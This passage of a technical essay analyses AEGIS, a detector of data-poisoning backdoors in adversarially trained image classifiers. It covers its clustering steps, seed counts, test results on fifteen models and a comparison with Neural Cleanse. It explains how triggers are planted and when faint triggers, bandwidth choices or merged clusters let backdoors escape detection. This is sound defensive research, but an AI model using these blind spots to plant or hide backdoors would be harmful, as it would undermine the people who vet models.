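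"Keeping the parts apart" can therefore mean that some statistical test distinguishes them, or that they form visibly separate groups. AEGIS needs visibly separate groups, because it plots the features of one class in two dimensions and counts the clusters. The evidence for such groups is good when a trigger works on almost any image, but weak when it works on only some images.

The evidence also comes mainly from standard models. Soremekun and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' work on Activation Clustering for the claim that clean and poisoned images form separate clusters, but Chen and colleagues used standard training. There is some reason to expect a similar result from robust models, because adversarial training favours features that only large pixel changes can alter, and a stamped handbag differs from a sneaker in many such features. A poisoned image would be harder to distinguish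 if its trigger were faint or if it already belonged to the target class. Long training may also draw the features of a class together, an effect called neural collapse.

### How a seed ends up in one part or another

Activation Clustering and SCAn both analyse training data that contains the poisoned images. AEGIS works without those images and uses translated images as substitutes, so it also relies on the premise that translation reaches every part of the class.

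In 2009, Erhan and colleagues ran activation maximisation, a related technique, from many random starting images and usually got the same final picture, according to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016). If translation behaved like this, all 500 seeds would give nearly the same image, however many parts the class had.

Nguyen and colleagues got around the problem by starting from averages of similar training images. They divided the training images of each ImageNet class into ten clusters by their features and averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster. For "movie theater", some of the resulting pictures show rows of seats and others show the front of the building at night. For "bell pepper", they include a single red pepper and a group of green ones. A class unit can thus produce quite different pictures, and the starting image affects which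 one appears.

This only partly supports AEGIS. Nguyen and colleagues started from averages that already resembled the picture they hoped to get, whereas no clean seed contains the trigger. Nguyen and colleagues also chose ten clusters in advance, so their ten pictures are not evidence that the class has ten parts.

A toy model, which does not describe any trained network, helps to show when seeds diverge. Suppose the early layers of a classifier compute $a$, the evidence for a shoe in an image, and $b$, the evidence for a square in the corner. Suppose also that translation can change $a$ and $b$ directly, in steps of length 1 that raise the class score $s$ as fast as possible, while the scores of the other classes stay fixed.

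If the score is linear, say $s=a+b$, its gradient is $(1,1)$ everywhere. Each step adds about 0.71 to both quantities, so the difference $a-b$ never changes. Every translated image shows more of both the shoe and the square, and seeds that start as one cluster remain one cluster, even though the training images consisted of shoes and stamped handbags.

Now suppose instead that

$$s=\log(e^a+e^b),$$

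which is close to the larger of $a$ and $b$ when they are far apart. An image can then score highly through a shoe or a square, and does not need both. The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial a}=\frac{e^a}{e^a+e^b},\qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial b}=\frac{e^b}{e^a+e^b}.$$

The two components add up to one, and the larger quantity gets the larger share. For a seed with $a-b=2$, the shares are 88 percent for $a$ and 12 percent for $b$. The step therefore increases $a$ much more than $b$, which makes the next step still more one-sided. Four seeds develop as follows:

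| $a-b$ at the start | Share of the first gradient that goes to $a$ | $a-b$ after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88% | 6.8 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 2.3 |
| −0.2 | 45% | −2.3 |
| −2.0 | 12% | −6.8 |

The two middle seeds start 0.4 apart and end 4.6 apart, so any seeds between them spread out over a range more than eleven times as wide. Seeds between 0.2 and 2.0 spread out by a factor of only 2.5. The middle of the cloud thins out fastest, and two groups form. This takes several steps. After one step, the middle seeds are only 0.7 apart, so the number of steps affects how distinct the groups look.

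The model also suggests why random starting images could all lead to the same picture. Seeds lead to different pictures only if some start with $a$ larger and others with $b$ larger. A classifier responds similarly to different images of pure noise, so they may all start with the same quantity larger. Photographs of ten kinds of product probably vary more in both quantities, which is a reason to use them as seeds.

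Real classifiers compute each class score as a weighted sum of the features in the last hidden layer, as in the linear version of the toy model. If translation changed those features directly, it would push every seed in the same direction, apart from the effect of the other classes' scores. But translation changes pixels, and a pixel's effect on those features depends on the earlier, non-linear layers and on the rest of the image. Any further divergence between seeds has to come from those earlier layers, and a trained network isn't guaranteed to behave like $\log(e^a+e^b)$.

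### Why the sizes of the groups mean little

The choice of $\log(e^a+e^b)$ is principled because $s$ is the logarithm of the mixture density at the start of this section when $a=\log(\pi_1p_1(x))$ and $b=\log(\pi_2p_2(x))$. The share of the gradient that goes to $a$ is then the probability that an image $x$ of the class belongs to the first part. If a classifier had learned the mixture perfectly, this term of its gradient would pull each seed mainly towards the part that the seed already fits best.

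This makes it possible to work out, under simple assumptions, how much the amount of poison matters. Suppose the logarithm of each part's density falls by half the squared distance from the image to the nearest typical member of that part. Take a clean handbag from Fashion-MNIST as the seed. The trigger covers fewer than eight pixels, so a square trigger can have at most four. Adding it to a dark corner takes a squared distance of 4. Turning the handbag into a sneaker takes at least 30, if drawing a white sole alone changes 30 dark pixels. Clean sneakers outnumber poisoned images by ten to one, which adds $\log 10\approx2.3$ in favour of the shoe. Altogether,

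$$a-b=2.3-\frac{30}{2}+\frac{4}{2}=-10.7,$$

so almost the whole gradient goes towards the square. The same would be true of nearly every seed that is not a sneaker, which is about 450 of the 500. Poisoned images make up 9 percent of the class, but about 90 percent of the translated images would have the square. If the attacker had used only a tenth as many poisoned images, $a-b$ would rise to about $-8.4$ and the result would hardly change.

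The share of seeds that reach a part thus depends mostly on what the seeds look like and how near they are to that part. The part's share of the training data has only a small effect in this calculation, because it enters through a logarithm. The sizes of AEGIS's clusters of translated images therefore can't be used to estimate the amount of poison. Cluster sizes do reflect the amount of poison in Activation Clustering, where every point is a training image. When Chen and colleagues poisoned 15 percent of a class, k-means usually put 15 percent of its images in one cluster and 85 percent in the other.

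The share of seeds that reach a part can also be zero, even if the backdoor works perfectly. Most image classifiers contain units that output $\max(0,z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Suppose that only one unit detects the square, and that its output is $\max(0,m-2)$, where $m$ is the total brightness of the four corner pixels. When someone stamps the square on a handbag, $m$ is 4 and the output is 2. When the corner is black, $m$ is 0, and the output stays at 0 if the corner changes slightly. The gradient through this unit is therefore zero, so it doesn't lead translation to start drawing the square, however many seeds with black corners are used.

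A large network is unlikely to depend on a single unit like this, and Soremekun and colleagues show encouraging examples. Their poisoned robust models produced two types of images for "Sneaker", for the digit 7 and for "Horse" in CIFAR-10. Some had visible features of the class, and others had a small square in the bottom right corner, where the trigger had been in the poisoned training images. The seeds did not contain the trigger, so the gradients must have introduced it. Translation can therefore reach the poisoned part in at least some robust models with a visible trigger, though we can't tell from a few examples how often it does.

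### How many seeds are enough

If a fraction $q$ of all possible seeds leads to a part, and the user draws $n$ seeds independently, then on average $nq$ translated images will belong to that part. The probability that none of them will is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

The table gives the results for several values of $q$ with AEGIS's 500 seeds, and the chance that 200 seeds would all miss the part.

| Share of seeds that reach the part | Average number among 500 | Chance that none of 500 does | Chance that none of 200 does |
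|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.7% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 8% | 37% |
| 0.2% | 1 | 37% | 67% |

With 500 seeds, the user will almost certainly get at least one image from a part that 1 percent of seeds reach. But the average is only five images, and a clustering method may well treat those as outliers from a larger group. If only 0.2 percent of seeds reach a part, 37 percent of runs will miss it. The chance that five runs with different seeds all miss it is 0.7 percent, but more runs won't help if $q$ is zero.

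The value of $q$ may also depend on the number of classes. If a trigger works only on images from one source class, and only seeds from that class lead to the triggered part, then $q$ can be no larger than that class's share of the seeds. With ten equally common classes, about 50 of the 500 seeds come from the source class. With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, an average of 0.5 seeds do, and there is a 61 percent chance that none do.

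Soremekun and colleagues varied the number of seeds from 200 to 800 on six models with visible triggers, which gave 42 combinations. AEGIS missed the backdoor in five of them, all with 400 seeds or fewer. This fits the idea that small samples can miss part of a class, but fewer points may also make the clusters harder to detect. For one CIFAR-10 model, AEGIS missed the backdoor with 200 seeds, found it with 300 and missed it again with 400, so chance evidently played some role.

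## The clustering procedure, step by step

AEGIS examines the classes of a model one at a time. For the "Sneaker" class of a Fashion-MNIST model, it works as follows.

1. Draw 500 seed images at random from the clean training data, whatever their labels, and translate each one into "Sneaker".
2. Take a sample of real sneakers from the same clean data.
3. Run both sets of images through the classifier and record the feature vector of each image.
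4. Join the two sets of feature vectors and use t-SNE to give every image a position on a two-dimensional map.
5. Count the clusters on the map with mean shift.
6. Flag the class if there are more than two clusters.

If even one class is flagged, AEGIS reports that the model has a backdoor, with that class as the suspected target. The real sneakers in step 2 are clean, so any square on the map must come from the translated images.

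Soremekun and colleagues do not state how many real images they add. Their pseudo-code also passes the mean-shift bandwidth to t-SNE, which has no such setting, instead of to mean shift, presumably by mistake.

### How t-SNE draws the map

The Fashion-MNIST models are ResNet-18 networks, which normally have 512 features in the last hidden layer. The ResNet-50 used for CIFAR-10 normally has 2,048. About a thousand points are spread very thinly over so many dimensions, which makes dense regions hard to find directly, so AEGIS reduces the features to two dimensions before clustering.

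van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced the method it uses. t-SNE tries to preserve which points are neighbours and does not try to preserve all the distances. It first converts distances between feature vectors into probabilities. If $r_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$, the probability that image $i$ would "choose" image $j$ as its neighbour is

$$p_{j\mid i}=\frac{\exp\left(-\|r_i-r_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\left(-\|r_i-r_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}.$$

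The larger the width $\sigma_i$, the more slowly the probability falls with distance. Suppose an image has only three neighbors, at distances 1, 2 and 4. With $\sigma_i=1$, their probabilities are 82, 18 and 0.05 percent. With $\sigma_i=2$, they are 54, 37 and 8 percent.

The user doesn't set these widths directly, but chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each image should have. Its definition is

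$$\text{perplexity}_i = 2^{H_i},\qquad H_i=-\sum_j p_{j\mid i}\log_2 p_{j\mid i}.$$

If an image divides its probability equally among $k$ others, the perplexity is $k$. In the example with three images, it is 1.6 for $\sigma_i=1$ and 2.5 for $\sigma_i=2$. t-SNE adjusts $\sigma_i$ separately for each image until the perplexity reaches the chosen value, so the width $\sigma_i$ is smaller for images in crowded regions than for isolated ones.

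AEGIS uses a perplexity of 30, within the range of 5 to 50 that van der Maaten and Hinton recommend. Soremekun and colleagues did not test other values, on the grounds that results were already known to be stable within that range. But the choice matters for small groups. If only five translated images contain the square, each has only four neighbours of its own kind, which can give a perplexity of at most 4. To reach 30, t-SNE has to widen $\sigma_i$ until many images without the square also count as neighbours of each of the five. This tends to pull a small group towards a larger one.

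The next step makes the probabilities symmetric. For $n$ images, t-SNE sets $p_{ij}=(p_{j\mid i}+p_{i\mid j})/2n$, so that every pair has a single value. It then gives each image a random position $u_i$ on the map and computes a corresponding value for each pair of positions:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|u_i-u_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}(1+\|u_k-u_l\|^2)^{-1}}.$$

A good map is one where the $q_{ij}$ are close to the $p_{ij}$. t-SNE measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

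$$C=\sum_{i\ne j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}},$$

and reduces it by gradient descent. The classifier plays no part in this, and the only things that change are the positions on the map. The gradient for one image is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial u_i}=4\sum_j (p_{ij}-q_{ij})\,\frac{u_i-u_j}{1+\|u_i-u_j\|^2}.$$

Each step moves the image against this gradient. If two images are closer neighbours in the features than on the map, $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$ and the step draws them together. If they are too close on the map, the step pushes them apart. The penalty for separating true neighbours is much larger than for placing distant images near each other, so the map shows neighbours more reliably than it shows distances between groups.

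The formula for $q_{ij}$ also helps to create gaps on the map. If two images should be a hundredth as similar as two images at the same position, a bell curve, $\exp(-d^2)$, would place them 2.1 units apart, while $1/(1+d^2)$ places them almost 10 units apart. Van der Maaten and Hinton designed the method to reduce crowding in the centre of the map, and as a result it separates moderately different groups well. The gaps make groups easier to count, but they can be misleading, as *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* shows with simple examples.

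### How mean shift counts the groups

A person could usually count the groups on such a map by eye. AEGIS automates this with mean shift, which Fukunaga and Hostetler introduced in 1975. Unlike k-means, mean shift does not need the number of clusters in advance, which is essential when that number is what the user wants to find.

The algorithm places a marker on every point and moves each marker repeatedly to a weighted average of the points around it. From position $v$, the next position is

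$$v'=\frac{\sum_i K(u_i-v)\,u_i}{\sum_i K(u_i-v)}.$$

The kernel $K$ sets each point's weight. In scikit-learn, the Python library that Soremekun and colleagues used, the kernel is flat, so every point within a distance $b$ of the marker, called the bandwidth, has a weight of 1, and all others have a weight of 0. If more of the points within the bandwidth lie on one side of the marker, their average lies towards that side, so the marker moves to where the points are denser until it stops at a peak in density. The algorithm then merges peaks that are less than a bandwidth apart, and the number left is the number of clusters.

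A made-up example in one dimension shows how much the bandwidth matters. Suppose three real images are at positions 0, 1 and 2, three translated sneakers are at 10, 11 and 12, and two translated images with a square in the corner are at 16 and 17.

With a bandwidth of 3, the marker that starts at 10 moves to 11, the average of the points at 10, 11 and 12, and stays there. The markers that start at 16 and 17 stop at 16.5. With a bandwidth of 6, the marker at 10 also reaches the point at 16, so it first moves to 12.25. From there it reaches 17 as well and moves to 13.2, the average of all five translated images. The markers that start at 16 and 17 also end at 13.2.

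| Bandwidth | Where the markers stop | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | at each of the eight points | 8 |
| 3 | 1, 11 and 16.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 and 13.2 | 2 |
| 13 | 8.6 | 1 |

AEGIS would flag this class with a bandwidth of 3 but pass it with a bandwidth of 6. A bandwidth that is too small instead splits even a clean class into many clusters.

Soremekun and colleagues used bandwidths of 35 for MNIST, 28 for Fashion-MNIST and 21 for CIFAR-10, which they computed with a scikit-learn function. By default, this function finds the radius around each point that contains the nearest 30 percent of the points, then averages these radii. The result would normally differ from map to map, and they don't explain how they got one value for all ten classes in each dataset.

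Changing the bandwidths by 3 in either direction caused the kinds of errors the example suggests. AEGIS missed a backdoor in one CIFAR-10 model when the bandwidth rose from 21 to 24, and lower bandwidths caused two false alarms. A user can't avoid these errors by choosing the bandwidth that gives the right count, because that count is unknown.

### Why an ordinary class gives two clusters

In AEGIS, even a class with only one kind of training image should form two clusters, one containing the real images and the other the translated ones.

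Soremekun and colleagues attribute this to translation exaggerating the features of the class. Suppose that real sneakers have values between 2 and 4 on a feature for soles, and that translation raises this feature to between 8 and 10. Every image's nearest neighbours are then of the same kind, real or translated, so t-SNE will draw two groups even if a person would say that all the images show sneakers. The 50 or so seeds that were already sneakers will probably join the translated group, because translation exaggerates their features too.

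They also suggest that the translated images reflect the other classes as well as the chosen one, which agrees with the earlier calculation from Bayes' rule.

The gap between real and translated images does not seem to depend on how Soremekun and colleagues trained their models. They found the same two clusters for class 0, airplanes, in a clean CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's laboratory. But the gap is an empirical pattern with exceptions. In one of their poisoned MNIST models, the digit 0 gave only one cluster.

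### What the real images add

Soremekun and colleagues report that a simpler version, which leaves out the real images and flags any class whose translated images form more than one cluster, causes more false alarms. They do not give a rate. Their example is the digit 6 in a robust MNIST model with a corner-square backdoor. The backdoor's target class was 7, so the 6 was clean, but mean shift divided its translated images into several clusters when no real images were on the map.

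Their explanation is that images with the trigger have different features from both the real images and the clean translations. That is a reason to expect a third cluster in a poisoned class, but it does not explain why real images would stop a clean class from splitting. The default method of choosing the bandwidth may be part of the reason. If a map has only 500 translated images, spread evenly over a circle, the nearest 30 percent of points to an image in the middle are 150 images, which lie within 0.55 times the circle's radius. If the map also has 500 real images in a separate group, the nearest 30 percent are 300 images, all still from the circle, and they extend to 0.77 times its radius. The bandwidth is then larger relative to the group, so mean shift is less likely to split it. This could have affected the digit 6 only if they computed the bandwidth separately for each map.

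The real images also serve as a reference for the person who interprets the map, who knows which points are real and can see whether they form a single group. But they make the final count more ambiguous. According to SUTD's *Keeping Your Backdoor Secure* (2023), a summary from the Singapore university where two of AEGIS's developers worked, two clusters mean that the model is clean and more than two mean that it is suspicious. A poisoned class can also produce exactly two clusters, in several ways:

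- Every translated image might show the square. The map would then have one cluster of real sneakers and one of images with the trigger.
- The translated sneakers might not be exaggerated enough to separate from the real ones, so that only the images with the square form a cluster of their own.
- The images with the square might merge with the other translated images, as in the one-dimensional example with a bandwidth of 6.

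AEGIS seems to have missed at least one backdoor because of a merger of this kind. Soremekun, Udeshi and colleagues (2020), in *Exposing Backdoors in Robust Machine Learning Models*, describe an MNIST model with two small squares as its trigger, for which AEGIS grouped translated images that had the trigger with ones that did not. Chance is a more likely explanation than theirs, which is that the translation budget of 60 was too low. Both the seeds and the starting positions in t-SNE are random, and 60, like the larger budgets, is probably too high to restrict anything.

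The user could deal with one of these cases by keeping the real images on the map but counting only the clusters that contain translated images, and flagging the class if there are two or more. This would catch a backdoor even if the translated sneakers landed among the real ones. It would not help if every translated image showed the square, but looking at a few of them would.

### The poisoned sneaker class

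For the Fashion-MNIST model with the corner-square backdoor, Soremekun and colleagues show the map of the "Sneaker" class and some of the corresponding images. One cluster contains the real training images, a second contains translated images that look like sneakers, and a third contains translated images with a small square in the bottom right corner. A model trained without the poisoned data gives only two clusters for the same class, the real sneakers and the translated ones.

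All the translated images came from the same run of PGD, with the same settings, so the difference between the sneakers and the squares must have come from the seeds. The rough calculation in the previous section suggested that about 90 percent of the seeds would lead to the square, but we cannot check this estimate because Soremekun and colleagues do not report the cluster sizes.

The caption of the map names three clusters, but according to the text and the table of results, mean shift found four, one of real images and three of translated images. Soremekun and colleagues don't say what the extra cluster contains. It could be a second type of sneaker, or images with the square that kept some features of their seeds, much as poisoned images in Yue and colleagues' plots formed smaller groups by original class. It could also be an artefact of t-SNE or of the bandwidth.

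This does not change the verdict, because three and four clusters are both more than two, but it matters for the claim that a robust model learns one representation for each distribution in the mixture. The attacker created two distributions, but the translated images formed three clusters. So even in the leading example, the number of clusters correctly suggests that there is more than one distribution but does not reliably show how many there are.

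### Looking at the images

AEGIS flags a class automatically, but a person has to judge what the clusters mean. Each point on the map corresponds to a known image, so the user can select a cluster and look at its images. This judgment is easy for the poisoned sneaker class, because ordinary sneaker photographs do not have a bright square in the corner, and a whole cluster of images that do strongly suggests tampering. The images also show roughly where the trigger is and what it looks like, which cannot be learned from the number of clusters alone.

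The user can then run a more direct test by adding a similar square to some clean handbags and checking whether the classifier labels them "Sneaker". If it does, this confirms the backdoor without relying on t-SNE or mean shift. If it does not, the copied square may differ too much from the original. Soremekun and colleagues stop at the inspection.

Inspection is less useful if the trigger is hard to see. Soremekun and colleagues also planted triggers so faint that they had to be amplified 10 or 25 times to show up in print. Translation might exaggerate a faint trigger along with the other features of the class, but their examples of translated triggers all show a visible square. With a faint trigger, the user might find two groups of translated images with no obvious difference between them, and would have to decide whether to trust the count.

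### Running time

The whole procedure took 5.1 to 5.4 minutes for each MNIST or Fashion-MNIST model and about 9.4 minutes for each CIFAR-10 model. The type of trigger made almost no difference to the running time. Soremekun and colleagues used rented machines with one graphics processor each. The robust models took an average of 25 hours to train, so checking one added less than 1 percent to that time.

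These models had ten classes, so each class took 30 to 56 seconds. AEGIS repeats the translation and clustering for every class, so a model with 1,000 classes would take between 8 and 16 hours at the same speed. An ImageNet model would probably take longer, because the images are much larger and each gradient step needs more computation.

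## Tests on adversarially trained models with planted backdoors

Soremekun and colleagues tested AEGIS on fifteen robust models, five for each of three datasets. For each dataset, one model was trained only on clean data, and the other four each had a different kind of trigger. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST models were ResNet-18s, and the CIFAR-10 models were ResNet-50s. The target was always class 7, which is the digit 7 in MNIST, "Sneaker" in Fashion-MNIST and "Horse" in CIFAR-10.

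Two of the triggers were visible. The localised trigger is the square in the bottom right corner, and the distributed trigger is a pair of smaller squares at the top left and bottom right. The other two were invisible and came from a method that Zhong and colleagues published in 2020. The static trigger is a faint pattern that the attacker adds to every image. The adversarial trigger is also faint, but the attacker derives it from a model and sample images, which makes it more powerful. Soremekun and colleagues used the faintest version of each.

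They also poisoned far more of the training images for the invisible triggers (30 percent) than for the visible ones (1 percent). On Fashion-MNIST, that is 18,000 images compared with 600. If those 18,000 are added to the 6,000 ordinary sneakers, three-quarters of the "Sneaker" class is poisoned. A tenth of the poisoned images show sneakers anyway, so about two-thirds of the class shows something else. Any difference between the results for visible and invisible triggers could therefore come from the trigger's visibility or from the thirtyfold difference in the number of poisoned images.

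### How well the backdoors worked

The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of test images with the trigger that the model assigned to class 7. The last column gives the average for standard models trained on the same poisoned data.

| Trigger | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average, robust | Average, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localised | 99.96 | 96.26 | 82.58 | 92.93 | 98.87 |
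| Distributed | 100.00 | 99.77 | 99.85 | 99.87 | 99.91 |
| Invisible, static | 37.53 | 33.33 | 21.08 | 30.65 | 60.36 |
| Invisible, adversarial | 59.87 | 61.00 | 22.72 | 47.86 | 44.29 |

The visible triggers clearly worked. The invisible ones had much less effect, and it is doubtful that they had any on CIFAR-10. About a tenth of the test images already belong to class 7, "Horse". If the model still recognised all of those, a success rate of 21.08 percent means that it classified about 12 percent of the other images as horses.

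The model might have labelled some of those photographs "Horse" even without the trigger. It classified 81.82 percent of clean test images correctly, 8.5 points fewer than the unpoisoned robust model. If all the extra errors were other objects labelled "Horse", they would make up about 9 percent of the non-horses. For the adversarial trigger, the corresponding figures are 14 percent with the trigger and up to 11 percent without it. Soremekun and colleagues do not report how often these models labelled clean photographs of other objects "Horse", which would show how much of the effect came from the triggers. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the loss of accuracy was too small to explain the success rates, so those backdoors were real, though weak.

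A faint trigger is likely to fail under adversarial training because it creates conflicting labels. Each poisoned photograph is a near copy of a clean one, which apparently stays in the training set under its correct label. The robust objective lets an adversary move every training image by up to 0.5. If the trigger is a change of less than 1, some images are within reach of both the clean deer and the poisoned deer, and the model would have to label each of them both "Deer" and "Horse", which is impossible. Soremekun and colleagues do not report the size of their invisible triggers, but the result for CIFAR-10 fits this account. The static trigger worked on 99.02 percent of images in the standard model, which was trained without this conflict.

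They conclude that standard models are more susceptible to backdoors than robust ones, because the average success rate over all four triggers was 75.86 percent for standard models and 67.83 percent for robust ones. But the gap comes almost entirely from CIFAR-10, where the averages were 87.8 percent for standard models and 56.6 percent for robust ones. On Fashion-MNIST the averages were nearly equal, at 73.8 and 72.6 percent respectively. On MNIST the robust models were more susceptible, with an average of 74.3 percent compared with 66.0 percent for standard models.

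### Other evidence on backdoors and adversarial training

Other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether adversarial training keeps backdoors out. Soremekun and colleagues cite Weng and colleagues (2020), who found that it makes a model more vulnerable to backdoors. By contrast, *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports that a backdoor's success rate was between 0 and 5 percent with PGD adversarial training. With ordinary training, the same backdoor worked every time at each level of poisoning, starting from 5 percent.

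The training errors in that experiment suggest that the adversarially trained network failed to learn the false labels. It misclassified 2 percent of its training images without poison and 7 percent with 5 percent poison, an increase about as large as the amount of poison. The standard network fitted 99 percent of the same poisoned training set, including the false labels.

The overlap argument is one way to reconcile this with the high success rates of AEGIS's visible triggers. Adversarial training should stop a backdoor only when the adversary can cover at least half the distance between a clean image and its poisoned copy. Adding four white pixels to a dark corner moves an image a distance of 2, so the adversary would need a budget of at least 1. Soremekun and colleagues used a budget of 0.5. With a larger budget, or a measure of distance under which the trigger counts as small, adversarial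 training might have kept the model from learning the same trigger.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found in extensive experiments that protection against backdoors depends mainly on the kind of change the adversary may make. Training against spatial changes, which distort an image's geometry rather than its brightness, gave notable protection against the usual patch triggers. They also proposed a combination of adversaries that protects against several types of backdoor.

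AEGIS's robust models were trained with a perturbation budget small enough for a backdoor triggered by a visible square to survive. A user who asked for stronger robustness might receive a model with less of a backdoor to detect.

### Which classes AEGIS flagged

The next table gives the number of clusters for class 7 in each of the fifteen models. AEGIS raises an alarm when a class has more than two clusters. Brackets show any other class that it flagged.

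| Trigger | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Localised | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Distributed | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Invisible, static | 2 | 3 (also 0, 1 and 8) | 3 |
| Invisible, adversarial | 2 (but 3 flagged) | 3 (also 4) | 4 (also 1) |

With visible triggers, AEGIS flagged class 7 in all six models and no other class in any of them. Every class in the clean models had exactly two clusters. Since the clean models had the same architecture and data apart from the poison, the extra clusters in class 7 are very likely due to the poison rather than anything peculiar about sneakers or horses.

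AEGIS performed much worse on invisible triggers than the headline result suggests. Soremekun and colleagues count five of these six models as detected, but AEGIS identified the correct class in only four. In the MNIST model with the adversarial trigger, the digit 7 had only two clusters, and AEGIS raised the alarm because the digit 3, which had not been poisoned, had three. A user who followed the alarm would have examined the wrong digit.

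Three of those four models also had false alarms. For the Fashion-MNIST model with the static trigger, AEGIS flagged T-shirts, trousers and bags as well as sneakers. It flagged ten classes across the six models, and only four of them were targets. Without checking class 7, it would still have raised an alarm in four of the six models because it flagged the wrong classes. Checking class 7 added an alarm in only one more model, the CIFAR-10 model with the static trigger.

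All six false alarms came from the models with invisible triggers, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. AEGIS examined 138 classes that were not targets, and 54 of them were in those models. If every such class had been equally likely to cause a false alarm, the chance of all six falling among those 54 would have been about 0.3 percent. This calculation treats the classes as independent, which they aren't, since three of the six were in a single model. Still, the heavily poisoned models seem to have more clusters in general. One possible cause is that 30 percent of the images in every class had a near copy under the label 7, which may have made the boundaries of the other classes less regular.

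Detection also did not increase with the strength of the backdoor. AEGIS missed class 7 in both MNIST models, where the invisible triggers had an effect, and found it in both CIFAR-10 models, where they may have had almost none. This makes more sense if AEGIS detects mixtures rather than triggers, because CIFAR-10's class 7 ("Horse") contained 15,000 extra photographs, nine-tenths of them of other things, whether or not the network learned the faint pattern on them. Training a model on the same false labels without any trigger would distinguish the two explanations, but Soremekun and colleagues did not do this.

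### What fifteen models can establish

The paper's summary gives a detection rate of 91.6 percent, no false positives among models, and a false-positive rate of 11.1 percent among classes.

AEGIS detected backdoors in 11 of the 12 models. If the twelve were a random sample of poisoned robust models, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate would be about 62 to 99.8 percent. If a detection counts only when AEGIS flags the right class, the rate is 10 out of 12, or 83 percent, with an interval of about 52 to 98 percent.

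The 11.1 percent rate in the summary comes from 6 false alarms in 54 classes, counting only the untargeted classes in the models with invisible triggers. Over all twelve poisoned models, the rate is 6 out of 108, or 5.6 percent. Including the 30 classes of the clean models lowers it to 4.3 percent. The summary's figure is the highest of the three and the most relevant one for a heavily poisoned model, given how the false alarms were distributed.

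The claim of "no false positives" rests on three clean models. If AEGIS wrongly flagged 63 percent of all clean models, three clean models would still all pass 5 percent of the time, so the data cannot exclude a rate that high at the usual level of confidence. A much lower rate could also be a problem. If a user checked 100 models, 5 of which had backdoors, and AEGIS wrongly flagged 10 percent of the clean ones, it would raise nine or ten false alarms and find four or five backdoors. At that rate, three clean models would all pass 73 percent of the time, so the experiment is quite compatible with it.

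These calculations favor AEGIS because the twelve poisoned models are not a random sample. They cover only three datasets, one family of networks, one target class and one training procedure. Soremekun and colleagues also chose the detection settings after preliminary experiments on the same datasets. They say they did this without overfitting, but they do not describe confirming the choice on a separate set of models.

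In the 2020 version of the paper, Soremekun and colleagues reported more impressive figures, with 70 detections out of 72 and 2 false alarms out of 648. The 72 cases were six models, all with visible triggers, each examined under twelve settings. The results give some indication of how sensitive AEGIS is to its settings, but they cover only six different backdoors.

### Neural Cleanse

Soremekun and colleagues compared AEGIS with Neural Cleanse, a well-known method based on trigger reconstruction, to argue that robust models need their own detector. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, treats a backdoor as a shortcut to a class. Getting a classifier to label every image a sneaker normally takes a large change to the images, but with a backdoor it takes only the trigger. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for a class that takes an unusually small change to reach.

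For each class, it reconstructs a trigger, and it adjusts the penalty on the size of the mask during the search so that the result works on more than 99 percent of the clean images. The size of a trigger is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels it replaces. Neural Cleanse then compares the sizes $s_1,\dots,s_K$ for the $K$ classes through an anomaly index,

$$A_k=\frac{|s_k-\mathrm{med}(s)|}{1.4826\;\mathrm{med}_j\,|s_j-\mathrm{med}(s)|},$$

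where "med" is the median. The denominator measures how far a typical class is from the middle, and the constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

Suppose the triggers for ten classes have sizes 10, 50, 55, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 70 and 75. The median is 61 and the median distance from it is 5.5, so the denominator is about 8.2. The class with size 10 gets an index of 6.3, far above the threshold, while the class with size 50 gets an unremarkable 1.3.

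Neural Cleanse worked well on the standard models for which Wang and colleagues designed it. All six of their backdoored models had an index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. For handwritten digits, the attacker's trigger had 16 pixels, and the reconstructed trigger had a size of 12 and was in the same corner. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, Neural Cleanse found the target but also wrongly flagged 23 other people.

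Soremekun and colleagues applied their version to two CIFAR-10 models with the localised trigger, one standard and one robust. The index for the "Horse" class was above 2 on the standard model but below 2 in all 14 runs on the robust one. They describe these runs as 14 settings, but both series of seven include the default, so there were only 13. At the default, the index for "Horse" was 0.68 in one series and 0.72 in the other, lower than for several clean classes.

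### Whether the comparison is fair

In these runs, Soremekun and colleagues used PGD to change 100 random images towards each class, then averaged the sum of the absolute pixel changes. As they describe it, each image gets its own change, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for one change that works on all images.

The two methods also measure different things. Neural Cleanse makes the trigger as small as it can while keeping it effective. PGD works within a fixed budget $\varepsilon$, and with a budget of 4 and steps of length 4 it will use up the budget almost at once. Assuming that $\varepsilon$ is a Euclidean distance, as elsewhere in the paper, the changed images for every class end up about equally far from their originals. The sum of absolute changes can then differ only through how widely the change is spread. If PGD changes $k$ pixel values equally, each changes by $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$,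 and the sum is

$$k\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{k}}=\varepsilon\sqrt{k}.$$

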